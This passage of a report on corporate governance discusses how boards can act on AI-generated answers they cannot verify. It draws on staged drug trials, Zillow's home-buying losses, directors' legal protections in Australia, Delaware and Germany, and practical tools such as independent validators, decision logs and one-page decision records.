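Sunstein's objection is convincing against a rule that any imaginable catastrophe can trigger, but weaker against one that first requires someone to explain how the harm would come about and why nothing would stop it. Dust from the catalyst could ruin the equipment downstream, but the value of that equipment limits the loss. If a volatile poison drifted over a town, there might be no such limit. The engineers should ask the same questions about the present process, so that the company does not assume it is safe merely because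 it is familiar.

They should also look for ways to limit the loss, such as a smaller reactor, sealed equipment or an automatic shutdown. If they succeed, the board can return to the formula. Otherwise, refusal is the better policy, even though the board will sometimes turn down a true answer.

### Rentosertib: a drug tested in stages

Drug developers have long raised their stakes in steps, and the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine has done so with an answer that came largely from AI. The company was looking for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that existing drugs can slow but not stop. It used one AI system to choose a protein called TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it, now called rentosertib. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), the work took about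 18 months from the choice of target to a candidate ready for preclinical development.

TNIK was a new enough target that a specialist could not simply have looked it up. Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The researchers first tested the molecule in animals and then checked its safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

The next trial, phase 2a, enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal groups, three on different doses and one on a placebo, who took their capsules for up to 12 weeks alongside their usual treatment. Rare side effects included liver damage and diarrhoea.

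*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml among patients on 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 ml among those on the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. The 95% intervals were wide, at 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with a 95% interval from just below zero to almost 250 ml, so chance could still explain the result. Data on the patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive.

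These results justified a larger trial but not selling the drug. On September 9th 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that doctors had given rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which should enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China. Participants will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the researchers will compare how fast lung capacity declines in the two groups. No regulator has approved rentosertib. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, if all goes well.

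The development of rentosertib shows that an organisation can act on an AI system's answer without first deciding whether it is true. At each stage, the researchers exposed people to a limited risk and collected evidence that could have stopped the project. None of that evidence depended on understanding how the AI systems had reached their answer.

It does not show that the answer was right, since phase 3 may still fail. It is also weak evidence of how often such systems are right, since Insilico has many other candidates, including nine it says it nominated in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

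Staging can also do harm by delaying something that works. The median patient with this disease survives for three to four years, about as long as approval will take. If the drug works, roughly half of today's patients may die before they can get it. Most regulators accept this delay because they cannot tell beforehand which drugs work, and a harmful one could also kill patients. A chemicals company loses only money if its catalyst is late, so it has less reason to object to a pilot.

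### Zillow: scaling up on a forecast

Zillow, an American company that runs property websites, increased its stake much faster. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. The business needed accurate forecasts of what each house would sell for three to six months later. Zillow had tested the idea on historical data and in simulations.

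Zillow aimed to stay within 2% of break-even on the houses it sold. It told investors on a conference call that it had instead made 5.76% above break-even in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to fall 5% to 7% short in the fourth (Zillow, 2021). Prices had first risen faster than its models predicted, and then it had paid too much for houses.

By then Zillow owned far more houses. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021) put its inventory at $491 million at the end of 2020 and $3.76 billion nine months later. Borrowing under its credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion. A 7% shortfall would have cost about $34 million on the 2020 inventory and $263 million on the 2021 inventory.

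On November 2nd 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had yet to take over (Zillow, 2021).

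Buying thousands of houses spreads the risk much less if the price forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If each forecast were wrong by 10% in a random direction, the errors on 9,680 houses would nearly cancel out, and the average would be off by only about 0.1%. But a change in the housing market moves most prices the same way, so the purchases were closer to one large bet than to thousands of small ones. The same applies to a company that converts ten plants to one catalyst, because a fault in the catalyst would appear in all ten.

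Zillow's early success at a small scale also could not show how the business would cope at a large one. Zillow ran short of people to renovate the houses, so it held them for longer and had to forecast further ahead. A pilot at the chemicals company could miss a similar problem if the full plant needed more of a rare metal than suppliers could deliver.

It is less clear how much of the loss the pricing model caused. Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that the company let managers raise the model's price by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter. The court orders that Zillow (2026) filed with its appeal to the Supreme Court summarise these allegations, but no court has found them to be true. If they are, the extra payments could account for much of the loss, since they were about as large as the shortfall Zillow expected on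 each house.

Zillow's lawyers denied fraud and said the company had disclosed the risks of a venture that did not work out, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). A court must still approve the deal.

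Anyone could compare Zillow's forecasts with sale prices a few months later. A board with a twenty-year demand forecast will get no such correction in time, which makes the case more troubling for that board. Zillow's failure is not evidence that price models are useless or that the original venture was foolish. The company still had 3.2 billion dollars in cash and investments when it stopped, so the loss did not ruin it. Its costlier mistake was to multiply its inventory more than sevenfold in nine months, before it knew how wrong its forecasts could be.

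## What the law requires of directors, and what the board should ask for and record

A pilot limits what the chemicals company can lose, but the conversion may still fail, and shareholders or a regulator may then sue the directors. A court would mostly examine how the directors reached their decision, because a careful board can still be wrong. Many countries protect directors in two ways, both dating from a time when all advice came from people. One covers reliance on information and advice from other people. The other, the *business judgment rule*, stops courts from second-guessing informed decisions made in good faith.

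### Reliance on people under Australian law

In May 2026 Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, gave a lecture on how AI affects these protections, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. He said he would mostly pose questions, because some of them might come before him in court. Any answers he gave are his opinions and are not legally binding.

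Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act protects a director who relies on information or advice from one of four sources:

- an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent in the matter
- a professional adviser or expert, on a matter the director reasonably believes to be within that person's competence
- another director or officer, on a matter within that person's authority
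- a committee of directors on which the director did not serve

The director must also rely on the advice in good faith and only after making an *independent assessment* of it, taking into account their knowledge of the company and the complexity of its business. If the director meets these conditions, the court presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless somebody proves otherwise.

An AI system is not on the list. Bell points out that the expert must be a person who gave or prepared the advice. So section 189 would probably not protect the directors if the catalyst proposal went straight to them from the AI system. If the head of research presented it, they would be relying on an employee, who may use AI. But Bell thinks the directors may then need grounds to believe she is competent in using AI responsibly, as well as in chemistry.

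The independent assessment is harder. Bell asks how a director can make one if nobody knows what data the answer rests on or how the system reached it. A court could hardly expect directors to redo the chemistry. But directors can assess the system's record, the test results, the reviewers' objections and the possible losses, and question the people who prepared this material. They would then be assessing the evidence for the answer rather than the AI's reasoning. It seems sensible to read the section as allowing this, but a court might want more.

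Section 198D lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", but an AI system is not a person. Directors who delegate to a manager who uses AI remain responsible for what the manager does, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the manager was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether a manager who merely passes the task to an AI system has in substance made a delegation that the Act doesn't allow.

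In the Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), Justice Lee said that directors may rely on what managers tell them without verifying it, unless they know, or with ordinary care would have known, facts that make this unsafe. Non-executive directors also cannot let management's advice replace their own attention to an important matter that belongs to the board. Converting a plant is such a matter, and directors who have heard that their own chemists cannot verify the proposal already know a fact that should prompt further questions.

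### The business judgment rule in Australia

Section 180(2) of the same Act contains the business judgment rule. A director who makes a business judgment meets the duty of care if she:

- makes it in good faith and for a proper purpose
- has no material personal interest in the matter
- informs herself about the matter to the extent she reasonably believes appropriate
- rationally believes that the judgment is in the company's best interests

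Courts have read the last condition generously. Bell quotes a 2018 judgment under which a belief is rational if it rests on some reasoning, even if that reasoning is unconvincing, but not if no arguable reasoning supports it. An earlier judgment, *ASIC v Rich*, holds that the director must have consciously made a decision.

Bell therefore considers it "extremely doubtful" that the rule could protect a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation. Such a director may have no reasoning of her own and may not have made a judgment at all.

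A director who votes for the catalyst pilot is in a much better position. Nobody can explain why the catalyst should work, but she can explain why a 2 million dollar trial is a good use of the company's money. The tests suggest a 60% chance of success, the pilot can reveal most failures, and the possible gain is far larger than the cost. None of these reasons depends on the AI system's explanation. The rule requires a rational belief that the decision is good for the company, and a director can hold that belief without knowing whether the AI system's answer is true.

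A director who loses the protection of the rule is liable only if the court also finds that she failed to act with reasonable care. But she would have to defend the quality of her decision in detail, which the rule is meant to spare her.

### Delaware and Germany

More than half of America's large listed companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is unusually influential. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) describes section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, which fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees and committees. Directors may also rely on an outsider if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was chosen with reasonable care. Unlike the Australian section, section 141(e) does not expressly require an independent assessment.

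The section also covers the company's own records, but the law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) argues that this does not extend to AI answers. People create and maintain company records under internal controls, and officers and experts can answer questions and have duties and reputations of their own. Raw AI output has neither kind of accountability. The firm advises directors to test the output and treat it as one input among several. Law firms' advice to clients tends to be cautious, but this advice fits the section's wording.

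German law is stricter about outside advice. The Federal Court of Justice's ISION ruling of September 20th 2011 concerned an executive board that had raised capital in a way the courts later declared illegal. The scheme came from a member of the company's supervisory board who was also a partner in the law firm that worked on it. The executives said they had relied on the firm in good faith. According to Langenbucher, the court rejected this defence and held that board members must check that an expert's opinion is plausible by comparing it with their own market knowledge and experience. Under the ruling, the adviser must also be independent and qualified in the question, and must have received the relevant facts and documents.

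In 2015 the same court explained that directors can carry out this *plausibility check* without repeating the lawyer's analysis. They should check that the adviser had the necessary information and considered it, and that the opinion does not contradict itself and answers the questions a layperson would ask.

Both rulings concern legal advice, so they may not apply in the same way to advice about a catalyst. If they did, the directors could check whether the system had received the plant's actual operating conditions and whether its predictions contradicted each other. But a language model can answer any lay question consistently and plausibly even when it is wrong. The independence requirement may be more useful. The ISION adviser was judging his own scheme, and a supplier that vouches for its own system's catalyst is in a similar position.

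| | Who or what directors may rely on | What they must do themselves | Difficulty with an AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 189 | Employees, experts, fellow directors and officers, committees | Make an independent assessment in good faith | The system is not a person, and nobody can follow its reasoning |
| Delaware, section 141(e) | Company records, officers, employees, committees and carefully selected experts | Rely in good faith and have reason to believe an outside expert competent | Raw output is probably neither a company record nor a person's advice |
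| Germany, ISION | An independent and qualified adviser with the full facts | Check that the advice is plausible | A false answer can be entirely plausible |

Langenbucher thinks AI fits neither of company law's existing categories, tools and human experts. The law assumes that directors who use a tool such as a spreadsheet still make their own decision. A human expert can explain why one thing causes another and say how the conclusion would change if a director's doubt were justified. An AI system finds correlations in data, and its explanation may sound right even when the system has made a mistake elsewhere.

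She does not conclude that boards must avoid such systems. In her example of an AI system that suggests a new antibiotic, the directors can treat the chance that the suggestion is wrong as a "known unknown", put a price on that risk and proceed, and the decision is clearly theirs. The catalyst is a similar case. She is more doubtful about an AI system that picks a new board member, because directors who follow its choice may have given up the judgment they were supposed to make.

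### Whether directors may have to consult AI

A board that ignores AI answers out of caution could also run a legal risk. Under the business judgment rule, directors must inform themselves, and Bell reports a growing argument that this will come to include consulting AI. Patrick O'Malley, one of the scholars he quotes, expects courts to ask whether the board used every generative AI tool that might have added something. Bell himself suggests that directors facing a decision that involves large volumes of data may benefit from asking whether they have consulted appropriate AI programs.

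German law requires a board to decide "on the basis of appropriate information". In *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, Helleringer and Möslein (2025) ask how a board could meet that standard without technology that analyses far more data than people can. They cite *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duties by preparing badly for a decision, whatever its merits. As AI tools become cheaper and more accurate, directors will find it harder to justify not using them.

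The argument has limits, some of which Helleringer and Möslein acknowledge. Courts let directors weigh the cost of more information against its benefits. Predictions from data are of little use when there is no relevant past to learn from, as in an unprecedented political crisis. Helleringer and Möslein also cite experiments in which people were poor at combining AI advice with their own reasoning and tended to rely completely on the advice.

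Bell thinks it may be too prescriptive to require boards to consult everything that AI could find. Boards often have to act quickly, and he thinks they should ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. His test is the better one for the catalyst proposal. A board that rejected the proposal unread would be poorly informed, because a cheap trial could have shown whether the proposal was worth 80 million dollars. But none of these arguments means that a board must believe an answer it has consulted.

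### Whether a documented procedure is enough

Scholars disagree about how much a good procedure proves. Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that existing Delaware law is adequate for AI. Under its *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case, directors are liable if they fail in bad faith to set up a system for reporting risks or consciously ignore its warnings. Courts ask whether the directors made a sustained and honest effort to supervise an algorithm, not whether the algorithm was good. Matera thinks AI changes only how directors prove that effort, so minutes, performance reviews, validation records and clear responsibilities will matter more.

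In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) fear that such records may hide directors' failure to exercise judgment. They borrow the sociologist Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" for checks that produce paperwork without anyone examining the substance. They argue that courts defer to directors because directors know the business and exercise judgment. If an opaque system has in effect made the decision, that reason no longer applies, and the business judgment rule may protect directors who left the judgment to the system.

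Matera disagrees with Montagnani and Passador less than it first appears, because both sides want boards to keep documents. Matera warns against blind reliance on AI and says that adopting it superficially can make directors look worse in court. Montagnani and Passador want traceable records of deliberation, a procedure for strange outputs and a note of any dissent from the system's recommendation. They are less willing than Matera to accept documents as proof that anyone thought about the decision.

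They seem right, because a language model can now write convincing minutes, complete with objections and replies, for a discussion that never took place. But some records are harder to produce without real judgment, such as those of a reviewer changing her estimate after finding a new fact, the board sending back a proposal, or a director adding a condition to the decision. These records show that the outcome was open, so a court, or the company itself, should give them more weight than a completed checklist.

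A Delaware case from 2026 shows what a damaging record looks like. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio behind *Subnautica* and agreed to pay up to 250 million dollars more if the studio's games sold well. According to Bell, Krafton's chief executive came to regret the deal. The company's lawyers warned him that firing key employees would not cancel the payment. He turned to ChatGPT, followed almost all its recommendations and later deleted the conversations. The court held that Krafton had broken the agreement, and the AI's output became evidence against him. Nobody brought the case as a breach of directors' duties, so it sets no rule about them. But it would be hard to argue that the chief executive used ChatGPT only to test his own judgment, since he rejected his lawyers' advice and followed ChatGPT's so closely.

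### What no court has decided

As of November 2026, no court in Australia, Delaware or Germany appears to have ruled on how these protections apply to a board that relied on an unverifiable AI answer. Several points remain open:

- whether directors make an independent assessment if they examine the evidence for an answer but cannot follow its reasoning
- whether an employee who merely passes on an AI answer has "given" advice within the meaning of section 189, which covers advice that a person has "given or prepared"
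- whether directors can show good faith with records of a procedure alone
- whether a board that refuses to consult AI can be too badly informed for the business judgment rule

Until courts answer these questions, a board's safest course is to have people supply the evidence and take responsibility for it, and to make a decision that the directors can explain without relying on the AI. A sensible board would do the same even if it did not fear being sued.

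### Three disclosures in the board papers

Directors cannot assess an AI answer if they don't know that they are reading one. Bell suggests that boards adopt a policy requiring managers to disclose whether they used AI for any report, advice or recommendation. Managers would also have to explain how they used it, including how they obtained the information and what they did to verify it, and say whether they consider the information reliable and accurate.

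Managers can satisfy such a policy with an uninformative sentence such as "AI tools assisted in preparing this paper, and management has reviewed the output." A useful disclosure for the catalyst would state that an AI system proposed the composition and the recipe, and that the chemists checked the references and the arithmetic. It would also state that nobody could confirm the explanation, and that management considers the proposal reliable enough to justify a pilot but not a conversion.

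In the third disclosure, the manager should state what the information is reliable enough to be used for. This disclosure is the most valuable because it makes the manager commit to a view. The same answer may be reliable enough for a 2-million-dollar experiment but far too weak for a 40-million-dollar risk.

Directors should make the same disclosures to each other. A director who uses a chatbot at home to summarise the board papers may miss a warning that the summary left out. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memorandum by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of the accounting firm PwC, advises boards to decide beforehand what happens when a director's AI analysis contradicts management's figures. It suggests sending the discrepancy to a named manager before the meeting, with a way to escalate it to the chair. Otherwise, directors and managers may spend the meeting arguing over two conflicting documents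 that nobody present can explain.

### A validator with no stake in the answer

Managers who sponsor a proposal are poor judges of the evidence for it. Banks have faced this problem for years with the mathematical models they use to price loans and measure risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervise American banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on such models. Other industries later used it as a template.

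The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance on April 17th 2026, keeps the central idea of *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by objective experts. These experts must know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, because the regulators consider both too new and too fast-changing. They also say the guidance is not enforceable and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the regulators will soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds. A chemicals company that copies the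 guidance is therefore adopting a good idea, but it should not claim to meet an official standard for AI.

The company could appoint a *validator*, perhaps a statistician who reports to the board's audit committee. She should not work for the head of research, be chosen by the supplier, or earn a bonus if the conversion goes ahead. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organisation, so a small company can hire an outsider.

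The validator cannot verify the catalyst either, but she can verify how the company arrived at 60%. She might check that the list of 50 earlier proposals includes all the failures, that the AI system had never seen the plant records used to test it, and that the finance department fixed the gain and the loss before it heard the estimate. She should repeat the calculations from the original data. Unlike the opponent at the board's review meeting, who argues against the proposal, she has to say how strong the evidence is, even if it is good.

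The validator also needs the power to delay a paper, because managers can ignore her if she can only comment. If the board has to decide before she finishes, it would be sensible to follow the Federal Reserve's guidance for urgent cases by telling everyone who will use the result what its limitations are and restricting how far they can use it. For the catalyst, the board could approve the pilot but refuse to sign any contract for the full conversion.

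A supplier may refuse to reveal how its system works. Under the guidance, banks that cannot get a supplier's code or data should still compare the product's results with real outcomes. The chemicals company can do the same with the catalysts it has already made.

### A log of answers and outcomes

To calculate a base rate, the company already needs a record of the AI system's proposals. The board also needs a log of its own decisions. For each important AI answer, this log should show the probability the board used, what it decided, who was responsible and what eventually happened. The company secretary or the validator should keep the log, because the sponsor of a failed project has a reason to leave it out.

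The log lets the board measure its own judgment. A common measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each answer, take the probability p that the board used and the outcome o, which is 1 if the answer proved right and 0 if it proved wrong. Then calculate

(p − o)²

and average the results. Lower is better, and somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25. Suppose the board gave ten answers a 60% chance each. If six proved right, it would score 0.24. If only four did, it would score 0.28, and it would have done better by saying 50% every time. Ten decisions are too few to prove much, but a board that never calculates the score cannot learn from it at all.

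If the log covers only the answers the board accepted, it will show when the board trusted a bad answer but not when it rejected a good one. The chemists could therefore choose a few rejected catalysts at random each year and make small samples of them. If several worked, the board would know that its procedure was discarding good answers.

The board can also use the log to find risks that no single paper shows. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks to consider the total risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, since a single fault could affect them all. The chemicals company might find that it has used the same AI system to choose a catalyst, forecast demand for the product and set the price. The three papers would then not be independent evidence for the conversion.

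### What the minutes should say

Board minutes should give the main points of discussion and the broad reasons for each decision, as Bell notes, but need not be a transcript. When a decision relies on an AI answer, the minutes should also record the probability the board used and what would make it reverse the decision.

Writing down that the board saw a 40% chance of failure shows that the directors knew about the risk and compared it with the gain. Some lawyers may object, because a hostile lawyer would read the figure out in court if the catalyst failed. But minutes that record only "the board was satisfied that the catalyst would perform as described" would be worse, because the evidence never supported that statement and a failure would then make the directors look either careless or dishonest.

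The conditions for reversing the decision are useful even if nobody sues, because they make it harder for managers to redefine success after the pilot. They should be specific enough that people who disagree about the catalyst would still agree on whether the conditions had been met. For example, a condition could be "a loss of more than 4% of its activity in the first 200 hours" rather than "disappointing results".

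The board should be careful about what else it keeps. Goodwin advises companies to treat the approved minutes as the only official record and not to keep an AI-generated transcript as well, because a lawyer could use any difference between the two to suggest that somebody had cleaned up the minutes. Bell adds that directors may speak less freely if a machine records every word. Directors' questions to a chatbot can also become evidence. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court held in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents that a defendant had made with a public AI tool on his own initiative.

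A board that follows this advice should still keep the evidence behind the decision, such as the test results and the reviewers' estimates, because the directors would need it to defend themselves. The company should keep that evidence for as long as the decision could matter. It should delete drafts and recordings on a fixed schedule, because deleting records only after something has gone wrong looks like concealment, and it should stop deleting them as soon as a lawsuit looks likely.

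### A one-page record for the catalyst

The board can put the disclosures, the validator's finding and the decision on one page and attach it to the minutes. Here is the page for the catalyst.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The new catalyst will reach the yield and lifetime stated in the attached specification, in this plant and with its own raw materials. |
| Decision requested | Spend $2 million on a pilot. This does not commit the company to converting the plant. |
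| Was AI used? | Yes. One system proposed the composition and recipe and predicted the performance. A second model compared 20 materials. |
| How, and with what verification? | A librarian and the chemists checked the references and the arithmetic. The system passed the plant-data test, and the second model picked the same catalyst. Nobody can confirm the explanation of why it should work. |
| Does management consider it reliable? | Reliable enough for a pilot, but not for a conversion. Ten of the system's 50 earlier proposals worked. |
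| Probability used | 60%, with a range of 35% to 77%. It would be 40% if the board counted only unfamiliar compositions. The reviewers' final estimates were 55%, 60% and 65%. |
| Gain, loss and break-even | $80 million, $40 million and 33%. Piloting first is worth $39.6 million on average, and converting at once $32 million. |
| Validator's finding | The calculations are correct. The weakest figure is the share of false proposals that would pass the pilot, which could be 30% instead of 10%. |
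| Strongest objection | The catalyst may lose activity too slowly for the pilot to detect. |
| What would reverse the decision? | The company will not convert if the catalyst misses the specified yield or loses more than 4% of its activity in 200 hours, if failure could cost more than $360 million, or if another company holds a valid patent and will not license it. |
| Still unknown | Whether the catalyst will last three years, and how many candidates the system considered before proposing it. |
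| Responsible person and review | The head of research reports at the first board meeting after the pilot. The validator enters the result in the log. |

The 360-million-dollar limit follows from the validator's doubt. If 30% of false proposals would pass the pilot, the chance that the proposal is right after a successful pilot is only about 82%. Converting is then worthwhile only if the possible loss is below 80 × 0.82 / 0.18, or roughly 360 million. Dust damage could cost 400 million, so the board should settle the question of dust before converting, even if the pilot succeeds.

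A page like this takes a day or two to prepare once the tests are complete. Most boards could spare that time for the few AI answers each year that could cost them tens of millions of dollars, but it would be wasteful for a summary of last month's sales.

### What boards do now

Surveys suggest that many directors use AI but few boards have a settled routine for it. DeNicola and colleagues report an October 2025 PwC survey in which 35% of directors said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. These boards used it to follow trends, compare their company with its peers, evaluate its performance, prepare for meetings and test strategy. Bell reports that 38% of directors in the same survey thought their boards received too little education about AI.

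Bell reports that 62.5% of business leaders in a British survey by the Institute of Directors in March 2025 used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes. A quarter named the lack of an internal AI policy, strategy or data framework among the biggest obstacles to adopting it. Bell's researchers examined the public documents of the 21 largest Australian listed companies in April 2026 and found no standard way of reporting on AI.

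*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports a later survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, in which 49% of directors said their boards were actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Board Intelligence, which conducted the survey, sells AI software to boards. None of these surveys shows how often directors act on an answer that nobody can verify, or whether their decisions improved.

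In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Lloyds describes its use of the tool, which comes from Board Intelligence, as a trial. The tool mainly helps executives prepare for meetings, and it may also review confidential papers and check decisions for bias. This may give directors better questions to ask, and it leaves the decisions to them. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, thinks AI could eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree, but calls giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

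Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board with voting rights in 2025. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law. Birchall reports that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

An AI system without a vote can still have great power over a board. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, gave a program called Vital observer status on its board. Its managing director later said the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions without Vital's corroboration. Bell points out that this was essentially a veto. Unlike SKAI, whose single vote can lose to the human majority, Vital could not be outvoted. A board should therefore pay less attention to an AI system's title than to how often the directors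 decide against it.

### Signs that the routine has become a formality

Any routine can decay, particularly if its early uses go well. Directors can look for these signs:

- The disclosures use the same wording in every paper, whatever the managers used AI for.
- The validator has never delayed a paper or changed an estimate.
- The reviewers' estimates are nearly identical from the start, or always end up just above the break-even probability.
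- Managers rewrite the conditions for reversing a decision after the results arrive.
- The log has many entries but few outcomes.
- The board has never rejected an AI system's recommendation, or has never accepted one.

None of these proves that the directors have stopped thinking. A run of good proposals might deserve approval, and a validator may have little to correct if managers prepare their papers well. A fall in objections could mean that the AI system has improved or that reviewers have given up. CLS Blue Sky Blog makes the same point about automated monitoring, where a decline in alerts can be as worrying as a sudden rise.

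A company can test this routine in a few days' work, using an old AI proposal that is known to have failed. Once or twice a year, the chair of the audit committee could remove the outcome and send the proposal to the reviewers and the validator among the genuine ones. They should know that such tests happen but not when, and the chair should withdraw the proposal before the board votes. If it reaches the board with a high estimated probability of success and a clean report from the validator, the company has learned that its safeguards don't work.
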